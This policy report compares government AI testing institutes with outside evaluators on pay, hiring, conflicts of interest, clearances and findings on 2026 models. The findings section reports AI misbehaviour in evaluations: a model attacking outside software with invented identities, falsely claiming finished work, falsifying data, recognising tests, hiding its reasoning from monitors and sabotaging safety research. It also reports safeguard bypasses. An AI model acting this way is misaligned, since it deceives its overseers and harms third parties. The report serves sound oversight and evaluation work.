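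The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with company staff and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. It had also renewed Boeing's broader delegated authority for three years from June 2025. Alternating weeks is useful because FAA inspectors stay in practice and can compare their findings with those of Boeing's staff.

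Aviation's safety record is a strong argument for delegation. No American airliner crashed with a heavy loss of life between February 2009 and January 2025, and the FAA delegated a great deal throughout. It could never have hired enough engineers to check everything. But aviation also has investigators who examine every crash and publish the cause, so the system gets corrected even when certification fails. An AI model that helps somebody plan an attack may leave no physical evidence to examine. A government should therefore be slower to delegate judgement of AI models than the FAA has been with aircraft, and if it places evaluators inside AI companies, it should pay them itself.

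### Which conditions AI testing meets

Contracted tests seem to work when the protocol is stable, the tester gets its sample without the manufacturer's help, somebody can repeat the test, and the agency has people who can challenge the result. The nearest AI counterpart is the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, launched in July 2026. According to NIST's (2026) road map, some participants supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and others supply models. NIST runs the models on data that their makers have never seen and publishes a ranking that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty.

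The programme is small so far. It started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds. The first three tests, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, don't measure whether a model is dangerous.

NIST's platform meets the condition of a stable protocol, because a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule is about as easy to specify as a brake test. NIST also improves on NHTSA's approach by withholding the data, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. But NIST's *FAQs* warn that results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. A brake test avoids this problem because it measures something every car has to do.

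Elicitation is much further from a stable protocol. AISI has already had to raise its token allowance for hacking tests, and the right number will probably change again. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework to help organisations build their own AI evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). This approach makes sense for a company checking whether a chatbot suits its call centre, but it also suggests that NIST doesn't yet see one protocol that would suit everybody.

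AI testing is weakest at letting testers obtain samples independently. NIST tests whatever model a developer chooses to submit, and taking part is voluntary. A developer could submit a version tuned for the test, or decline to take part if it expects a poor score. Testers can obtain a model themselves once it is on sale, or download it if the developer publishes the weights, as CAISI could with GLM-5.2. This is like buying a car from a dealer, and it is enough to check a developer's claims about a released product.

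The public version of a model comes too late for pre-deployment testing, and its safeguards hide some of what the model can do. So the developer has to supply the model for testing. A law could at least require the developer to give the tester a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and to show later that the released model has the same one. An inspector would still have to check the surrounding software, including the safeguards, which can change from week to week. A similar check would have been of some use to the FAA, whose engineers assessed one version of MCAS while Boeing was building another.

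Tests should be much easier to repeat in AI than in the older industries. A crash test destroys the car and a drug trial can take years, but running a question set again takes only computing time. NIST wants its platform to become fully automatic. The platform could also make secret tests such as DualChem easier to check, because a government computer could hold the questions, whoever wrote them, and run new models on them without releasing them. NIST plans enough security for sensitive but unclassified material, so tests built on classified intelligence would have to run elsewhere. Repeating tests helps less with elicitation, where scores depend on each team's effort.

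Britain has staff who can challenge the result of a test. The United States has a few, but the FAA's experience suggests that a few may not be enough when the company being checked has all the detailed knowledge. CAISI would have fewer products to check than NHTSA, which has to watch 600 car models. If Congress required six large developers to undergo an assessment twice a year, CAISI would have 12 reports to check, and 12 people working only on those reports could spend a person-year on each. That would be plenty for reading transcripts and rerunning question sets, but it would barely cover one repeat of an expert attack on the model, which takes at least 10 people for a month by the estimates that Stein and colleagues collected.

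## Pay, hiring and staff turnover

People who can challenge a developer's test results could usually earn far more working for the developer. A government with its own testing team has to recruit them on public salaries, while outside evaluators do their own hiring and most have more freedom over pay.

### What the jobs pay

Governments and developers both hire red teamers to attack models' safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* vacancy, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered £65,000 to £145,000 depending on experience. The closest equivalent at a developer, Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), offered $320,000, over 60% more than the institute's maximum.

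The gap is just as wide for people who run evaluations day to day. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a CAISI vacancy from February, offered $121,785 to $197,200. In August, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offered $286,000 to $503,000, so METR's lowest salary for this work is 45% higher than CAISI's highest.

The table also includes Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a post at the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), and an Apollo Research vacancy listed on the Effective Altruism website. The conversions use the rate in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which put £145,000 at about $195,000.

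| Employer | Job | Yearly pay | Advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, London | Security researcher | £45,505–£51,465 ($61,000–$69,000) | June 2026 |
| AISI, London | Misuse red team | £65,000–£145,000 ($87,000–$195,000) | September 2026 |
| CAISI, United States | Frontier assessment | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 |
| Apollo Research, London | Research on deceptive models | £100,000–£200,000 ($134,000–$269,000), plus shares | Undated |
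| METR, Berkeley | Running evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Safeguards red team | $320,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Hacking red team | $320,000–$850,000 | 2026 |

Technical jobs generally pay more in San Francisco than in London, so the comparison with Anthropic exaggerates what a Londoner gives up by joining AISI. Apollo Research also hires in London, and its top salary is £55,000 higher than AISI's. AISI narrows that gap a little by paying 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which is worth about £21,600 a year at its top salary.

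But advertised salaries leave out company shares, which can be worth far more. According to The Star, Anthropic's value could soon reach $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that price, £10,000 of shares from early 2023 would be worth about £2 million, before allowing for any new shares the company has issued. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest.

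Outside organisations don't always pay better than government. The Turing Institute's post was a two-year contract that paid less than AISI's most junior level. METR advertises salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and can pay that much because donors fund it and no public pay scale applies. A government probably couldn't get round its own pay limits by funding universities.

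### Getting round the civil service

AISI raises pay mainly by adding an allowance to ordinary civil service salaries. Its most senior researchers get a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which is nearly half of their total pay. AISI also keeps these jobs outside the government's pay framework for digital staff.

When AISI advertised its most junior research level in autumn 2025, the base salary was £35,720 and the allowance brought total pay to between £65,000 and £75,000, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. A year later the base had risen to £39,850, but AISI had cut the allowance by the same amount, so total pay was unchanged. A recruit's only gain was a larger pension contribution, while prices had gone up.

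AISI's *Careers* page also mentions consulting contracts and secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff. In 2024 AISI agreed to create secondment routes with Canada's institute, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The same report announced an office in San Francisco to attract American talent. The careers page now lists London and six other British cities as locations, but not San Francisco, so the office seems to have done little for recruitment.

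Culture may have mattered more than pay at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *About* page describes an organisation designed "like a startup in the government", and applicants don't have to answer interview questions in the civil service's usual rigid format. Staff can pursue their own research ideas, publish, and work on models that nobody outside the developer has seen. DSIT had one AI researcher in June 2023. Less than a year later AISI had more than 30, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. The Star reported that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some call a "tour of duty". Early access to models is part of the attraction, so AISI will also find recruiting harder if developers keep withholding models from it.

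CAISI has fewer ways around the pay and hiring rules. A 2026 advertisement for security researchers at CAISI used direct-hire authority, which lets a US agency with a severe shortage of candidates make offers faster, without ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. NIST also has its own pay system, which ties pay to performance. But neither raises the pay limit, and the $197,200 at the top of CAISI's range is also the 2026 limit on most federal salaries.

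CAISI requires American citizenship, and appointments can last up to four years. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. Someone leaving a developer would give up most of their pay for a job that might end after a year. CAISI also takes guest researchers and works with nonprofits, which gives it access to some people it could not hire.

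Kalkar and colleagues suggest that governments might do well to exempt the body that licenses private testers from public salary caps. The same exemption would work for the government's own testers. If AISI paid 100 technical staff the midpoint of METR's range, about £293,000, instead of the midpoint of its own, £105,000, it would spend about £19 million more a year before taxes and pensions. The Treasury's extra £120 million, spread over four years, would cover this but leave only about £11 million of it a year for everything else. Ministers would also have to defend paying officials nearly £300,000 each, which is probably the bigger obstacle.

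### Departures and closed vacancies

Two of AISI's most senior technical people left their posts in 2026. In June its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, announced a new nonprofit, Resolution, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team, and others from that team joined them. Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung stays on as vice-chair and has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

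Other staff had already left AISI. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, then AISI, then OpenAI, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. Tom Reed, who also used to work at AISI, now interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. AISI's careers page describes Yarin Gal as a former research director.

More people on this short list went to nonprofits than to developers, which is weak evidence that money isn't the main reason people leave. It's weak because a chief scientist who founds an organisation is more likely to make news than an engineer who joins Google. Irving's group also did alignment research, so its departure probably hurt AISI's testing of new models less than AISI's other work.

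CAISI's staff losses are harder to count because ABC News gives no figure for them, though it reports that the centre has no permanent leader. Departures matter more in a small team, since three would be a quarter of a team of a dozen but less than 3% of AISI's technical staff.

Neither institute was recruiting testers at the end of the year. At the end of September, the careers page of the American centre, now called CAISI, listed six teams, and none was hiring, although the centre's advertisement a few months earlier had mentioned a "severe shortage of candidates". A centre that has closed its vacancies is short of money, permission to hire or managers, and higher salaries alone won't help it. Paying a dozen people the maximum salary would cost $2.4 million, about a quarter of CAISI's budget, so lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

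AISI had no open technical jobs in late November, a month after the Treasury announced its extra money. It may have been between hiring rounds, since its red team had been hiring until the end of September.

Outside evaluators publish even less about who leaves. At least one researcher has moved from an evaluator to a developer. Mikita Balesni, once listed as a research scientist on Apollo Research's *Our Team* page, later worked at OpenAI. High pay should help METR keep its staff, but METR doesn't publish its turnover, so outsiders can't check.

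### Useful experience and divided loyalties

Governments need people who have worked at AI developers. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Leung had led OpenAI's governance team. Such people know how companies build models, which shortcuts rushed teams take, and what to ask for when a developer claims a test is impossible.

Testers who used to work for AI developers can't bring their old employer's secrets. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and called this a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Some of the material may have gone to an outside safety organisation, according to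 Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Whoever is right, the case will probably make developers' staff more cautious about talking to former colleagues who now work as testers.

A tester may be too lenient with a former employer, especially while still holding its shares. The hope of a future job with a developer may be a bigger problem. AISI's red team attacks the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI, shares its findings with them, and offers recruits the chance to collaborate with both. A junior tester on £70,000 who does this well is also showing their skills to companies that pay several times as much. This could make the tester work harder, since developers want people who find flaws, but it also gives the tester a reason not to embarrass the company in public.

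Existing rules deal better with shares than with future jobs. CAISI staff must file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and every year afterward. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can make a departing official wait before joining a company or avoid certain work there. Apollo Research has published its own norms on conflicts of interest. But it has become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and its staff can now hold Apollo shares that could gain value from business with developers.

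Besides waiting periods, Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to disclose their financial ties. Kalkar and colleagues would bar testers from selling advice to companies they evaluate. American law already places similar restrictions on accountants.

Waiting periods would cause problems for an institute hiring from such a small field. If AISI made everyone from a developer wait a year before testing any model, it would go that year without the experience it had hired them for. A narrower rule would keep people away only from their former employer's models. In a team of 12 with three people each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at least nine could still test any given model. But if only two people on the team know biology and one of them came from Anthropic, the rule would halve the team's biology expertise whenever it tested an Anthropic model. Making staff wait before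 joining a developer after they leave the institute would not directly harm the institute, though it may put off recruits who want to work in government only briefly.

### Whether outsourcing adds people

Supporters of outside testing hope that evaluators will attract people whom governments can't, but evaluators may compete with governments for the same people. Resolution, an outside evaluator, plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people whom other groups need. They don't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so Resolution will hire more experienced researchers than it trains.

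METR's advertisement is the best evidence that the hiring pool can grow. METR wants strong software engineers who work quickly and notice details, and it treats an understanding of research as a bonus. Many engineers fit that description, and most have never worked on AI safety. AISI's red team, by contrast, looks for hands-on research experience with language models and a publication record. So a government could probably pay outsiders to run many more tests without emptying its own team, but spending more on new methods of attack would mostly raise the pay of a few specialists.

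Citizenship rules strengthen the American case for outsourcing, because METR can probably sponsor a visa for a foreign engineer whom CAISI isn't allowed to employ. This argument doesn't apply in Britain, where AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs.

Government teams may also be better at training people. AISI's red team takes junior researchers, and its lowest pay level starts at £65,000, which is a good salary for a beginner and cheap for an employer that expects to train them. If they later join METR or Apollo Research, AISI loses staff, but the field still has more trained testers. Brundage and colleagues call for the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Kalkar and colleagues point out that nobody can yet certify that a newcomer is competent, so a few years at AISI may be the closest thing to a qualification.

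Employers already have records that would settle much of this argument. AISI could publish how many of the 30 or so researchers it had in May 2024 are still there, and where the others went. It would need to separate people whose secondments ended on schedule from those who resigned. Evaluators could publish where their recruits came from. If METR hired 20 people in a year and 15 came from ordinary software companies, universities or developers, outsourcing would be adding testers. If those 15 came instead from AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, governments would be paying more for the same people. Records of offers that candidates turned down because of pay would show whether AISI's £145,000 limit is the real obstacle. CAISI could start by explaining why it stopped hiring.

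## What government and outside testers have found in the same models

METR pays its evaluators far more than CAISI does. If higher pay brings more skill, outside evaluators should find things in a model that government staff miss. Both groups examined several models in 2026, and their findings don't clearly favor either. AISI made the two most worrying discoveries: it found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it saw GPT-6 Astra attack other people's software in simulated exercises. Outside evaluators have published far more about biology and about how much work models can do alone.

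Most of these results come from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, so the developer usually controls the summary. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an exception because anyone can download it. British and American officials tested it jointly, and Anzen Research, which publishes independent safety audits, examined it separately.

| Model (2026) | Government testers | Outside evaluators |
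|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | AISI: hacking, sabotage | Andon Labs and others: behaviour |
| GPT-5.5, April | AISI: hacking, safeguards. CAISI: hacking, biology | Irregular: hacking. SecureBio: biology. Apollo Research: deception |
| Kimi K3, July | AISI and CAISI together: hacking | Anzen Research: misbehaviour, persuasion |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | AISI: unsanctioned attacks, sabotage, ease of monitoring | Irregular: hacking. SecureBio: biology. Apollo Research: deception |

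### GPT-5.5

Three groups tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills for OpenAI. All found it better than earlier OpenAI models, but they disagreed about how much. According to OpenAI, the model solved 90.5% (±13 points) of AISI's expert tasks at least once in five tries, against 71.4% (±20 points) for GPT-5.4. It also completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had never done. Irregular measured a proportionally larger rise, from 9% to 26%, in the average success rate on its long attack scenarios. CAISI's specialists, probing by hand, saw only a marginal improvement on the older GPT-5.3-Codex. These results can all be right, because the tests were different, but a government that relied on only one of them would have got a misleading impression.

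AISI and Irregular agreed that the model had limits. AISI thought the model could attack small, badly defended networks once someone had given it access. Irregular thought its weak operational security (its ability to stay hidden) would hold it back in real attacks.

Small differences between scores mean little, even when one team does all the testing. Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A few weeks later, AISI scored it at 68.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.4%, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Mythos Preview's score had changed by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

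AISI's work on the safeguards mattered more. Its red team took six hours to develop a single method that bypassed them on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the result because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration error. OpenAI reported that the released model blocked every serious bypass that its private red-teamers had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word. The complaint is fair, and it would apply equally to a nonprofit that found the bypass and then couldn't retest.

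In biology, the outside and government findings seem to contradict each other, but they may both be correct, because a model can beat human experts without being much better than its predecessor. SecureBio tested two early versions of the model for a week with content filters switched off. The later version beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests and ranked at or near the top among AI models. CAISI, working with other US agencies, tested a version trained to refuse less. It found no broad increase over GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the year before, in the model's ability to help biology experts in imagined national security scenarios. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan was still a critical concern, but a reader of CAISI's summary could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

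Only Apollo Research's results covered deception. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo found no other deceptive actions in its tests of this kind.

### GPT-6 Astra

A government team found a problem in Astra that OpenAI's own tests had not shown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave models very hard hacking tasks, planted a second target in the equipment surrounding each task, and recorded whether the model attacked that target instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

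AISI set a different trap by giving Astra a hard hacking exercise in which the internet seemed to be open by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated everything Astra touched, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. Some were supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people rely on, and Astra invented false identities and made harmless contributions to win developers' trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

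On 28 September AISI reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models, roughly the opposite of what OpenAI's trap had suggested. OpenAI's card gives AISI's counts but not that comparison, which the public learned only because AISI could publish its own findings. AISI's result doesn't show that OpenAI ran its test badly, because OpenAI had warned that its own result of zero was limited evidence about other tasks. AISI based its exercise on recent cases of models attacking real open-source software, including one that happened during its own testing. A private team with the same experience could probably have designed the same exercise.

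Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat the lower rate as substantial evidence of good behaviour, because Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

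AISI had the same problem, but there it could have raised the result. Apollo's 17 is too low if Astra behaves well when it detects a test, while AISI's 60 is too high if Astra attacks outsiders only when it detects that they are fake. AISI is running further experiments to find out.

AISI and OpenAI also both found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol can. In AISI's tests, Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI compared passages of similar length and got 61% for Astra and 16% for Sol. Both results suggest that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. AISI ran out of time before it could test this control on longer tasks in which the model uses tools.

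OpenAI's own staff made the most serious finding about hacking. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI ran up to 64 copies of Astra together for many hours, they broke into the current release of a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. The company then gave Astra its highest risk rating for hacking. OpenAI may have spent more on computing than Irregular could, and a government team with an ordinary budget would probably have missed these attacks too.

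The closest thing to a repeated test is in biology. SecureBio wrote a set of 322 virology questions on which human experts average 22%, and both SecureBio and OpenAI ran it on Astra. SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer and got 57.8%. OpenAI got 55.8% when it counted refusals as wrong and 63.1% when it counted them as right. By SecureBio's method, OpenAI's figure would be about 60%, close to SecureBio's own. This suggests that, for a fixed question set, who runs the test matters less than how refusals are scored.

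### Claude Mythos and the Lords exchange

AISI was the first to report that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed "The Last Ones". The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, but AISI pointed out that it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to hack industrial systems. About a month later, a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Results from different testers are therefore comparable only if they tested the same version of the model.

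Anthropic lists outside testing of Mythos Preview, by Andon Labs and others, as evidence of how the model behaves, so that testing doesn't check AISI's hacking scores. AISI also tested whether the model would sabotage safety research, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* called the pattern of results "troubling". For the next generation, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that METR's test results matched its own view that the model was still well below its human engineers at AI research. METR was less reassuring when it later saw unpublished data for Anthropic's August risk report. This suggests that evaluators' access affects their findings at least as much as their skill does.

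No published evidence supports the most serious claim about a government finding. On 16 June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway, called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches.

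According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record, the minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators. The minister neither confirmed nor denied the weaknesses. On new powers, the minister said existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own sectors. By then the US government had intervened and both models were unavailable worldwide. Another peer understood that security flaws were the reason.

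If the claim is accurate, government testers found a serious problem and Anthropic went ahead with the launch anyway. But Anthropic may have fixed the problem first, or judged that its other protections were enough. The minister also told the House that AISI publishes its findings, yet AISI's list of publications in late October had no report on either model's safeguards. AISI could settle the matter by publishing when it reported the weaknesses, when Anthropic responded and whether a retest succeeded, without describing the weaknesses.

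### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. It compares Kimi K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, then the best freely downloadable model for hacking.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a public hacking test | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
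| Full takeovers in its 41 tasks | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts. No model had done so before Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks. AISI and CAISI called the work preliminary because the way they had to host the model limited them to a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

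The governments didn't test whether Kimi K3 misbehaves without being asked, but Anzen Research did. Anzen found that scores for misbehaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between the two configurations it used, and that the model nearly always recognised when it was being tested. It also warned that some of its refusal figures may reflect filters added by the company hosting the model. Anzen published all its logs, so others can check its work more easily than the governments' private tests.

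### Who is ahead in which field

| Field | Government testers | Outside evaluators | Stronger public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AISI: whole simulated attacks, safeguard bypasses | Irregular: large sets of challenges on real products | AISI, narrowly |
| Biology | CAISI: a short summary | SecureBio: scores, refusals, expert review | Outside evaluators |
| Chemistry | Almost nothing on these models | Almost nothing on these models | Too thin to tell |
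| Deceptive or unsanctioned behaviour | AISI: attacks on outsiders, sabotage | Apollo Research: false reports, falsified data | About even |
| Autonomous work | Little outside hacking | METR: AI research tasks | Outside evaluators |

AISI's lead in testing models' hacking skills is partly due to private firms. It built its advanced tasks with Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder, and "The Last Ones" with SpecterOps. The best government testing is therefore already joint work, and AISI and Irregular can't be compared as fully separate testers. AISI's advantage is that it has run the same simulations on models from several developers over many months, which makes the scores much easier to interpret.

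Evidence on chemistry is thin because developers give it less attention than biology. OpenAI puts biology first because it thinks biological attacks could do more harm, and it uses its biology results to rate both biological and chemical risk. Scale AI has published its DualChem results, but nobody has published a government team's results on the same questions.

### Why the comparison is unfair

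Developers choose who sees an unreleased model. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, so AISI couldn't look for flaws in it before release. These system cards don't show that any developer picked lenient testers, but the public can't rule it out.

Testers with access to a model don't all get the same level of access. Frequent refusals by GPT-5.5 limited one of SecureBio's assessments, while CAISI had a version that refused less. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with an older model's. AISI expected summaries of Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long hacking runs.

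Only some findings reach the public. METR disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5, unlike its other published reports, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. CAISI can publish at length on Chinese models that anyone can download. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long, while CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 take up a few sentences of OpenAI's card and contain no scores. Results on foreign models can also be delayed. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

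AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a written answer to Parliament (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). A year later, only about half a dozen of its posts had each covered a single model. This public record makes AISI look better than it is if it publishes mostly striking findings, and worse if it withholds its most alarming results for security reasons.

### A fair trial

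A fair trial would give a government team and an outside team the same frozen copy of an unreleased model. The trial could compare AISI with Irregular on hacking and with Apollo Research on deception, and CAISI with SecureBio on biology. Each team would get the model's full written reasoning, a version that refuses less, the same token allowance, four weeks, and equal time with the developer's engineers. Neither team would see the other's results before handing in its own report. Somebody with no stake in the outcome would then publish both reports, leaving out dangerous details.

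Comparing two teams' tests of a model's abilities is fairly simple. If a team shows that the model completed a task without cheating, the model can do that task. The team with the higher verified result is therefore closer to the truth, and the difference between the results is what the other team missed.

Behaviour is harder to score because nobody knows in advance which faults a model has. To solve this, the organisers could train known faults into a copy of the model, such as deliberately failing certain tests, then count how many each team finds and how many false alarms it raises. AISI has published a study of this kind, an "auditing game" that tested ways to detect models that underperform on purpose.

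If the organisers hid ten faults in a single round, and the government team found seven and the outsiders five, luck could easily explain the difference. To be reasonably sure of detecting a true difference between teams that find 70% and 50% of faults, they would need roughly 90 faults, spread over several models so that a method that happened to work well on one model couldn't decide the result. They should also record staff time and computing costs, since a team that finds slightly fewer faults for a tenth of the money may be better value.

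Developers have little reason to volunteer for a contest that might embarrass them, so the first round could use Kimi K3 or another model that anyone can download. The teams would need only computers and people, and could retrain the model to reduce its refusals. This round would measure skill at testing. To also measure the value of secret intelligence, the organisers could let a second government team use intelligence about likely attackers to design its tests, and see whether it found dangers the other teams missed.

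## Security clearances and classified threat information

Intelligence about likely attackers is usually classified, so only people with a security clearance may read it, and only in approved places. An outside evaluator such as SecureBio can hire excellent biologists and still have no right to see intelligence about a terrorist group's plans. But governments have been clearing outsiders for secret work for decades, so officials don't have to do this part of the testing themselves.

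### What has to stay secret

Most parts of an evaluation don't require classified information, including how many tokens a model gets, how testers score its answers, and how a study of novices divides its volunteers. Classified information matters mainly when testers decide what to test. A weapons specialist can tell which answers would help somebody build a weapon, and an analyst who knows what a hostile group has tried can tell which gaps a model might fill. The questions they write are also sensitive, because they show which problems matter most.

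The pass mark and results of a test can also be secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model did.

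The NSA also has its own reasons to keep results secret. It is testing a version of Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A published score would hint at what the agency can do. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because a safety tester should worry about the same abilities that a spy agency wants to use.

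Testing models for nuclear weapons risks requires the most secrecy, and Anthropic says the sensitivity of the information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. Biology requires much less because, as Thurnherr and colleagues noted, much of that work involves ordinary laboratory skills. Hacking is in between, since AISI and Irregular get useful results from tasks they wrote themselves, and intelligence mostly adds knowledge of how real attackers work and whom they target.

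### Clearing a person

In the United States, an employer with secret work to do submits a person's forms, investigators check the person's history, and officials decide. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, gives the latest average waits for contractors' staff, in days:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
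| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The decision takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators would address less than half of the wait. These figures look worse than older ones partly because the government used to report only the fastest 90% of cases. GAO found that much of the data given to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 underestimated the wait.

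Many people start work sooner than the table suggests. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates that about 80% of the workers the government vets start after a preliminary decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data, and many of those jobs don't involve classified information. Someone who already has a clearance can move between organisations within the Pentagon's system in about two days.

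Britain has three main levels of security clearance. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) is the lightest, Security Check (SC) covers most secret work, and Developed Vetting (DV) covers the most sensitive. The government's vetting service aims to finish 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95. The NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the service met the DV target in 7% of cases in April 2022. Jarvis (2025), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that the service now meets all its targets. The British figures are targets for the fastest 85% of cases and the American ones are averages for all cases, so comparing them doesn't show how much quicker Britain is.

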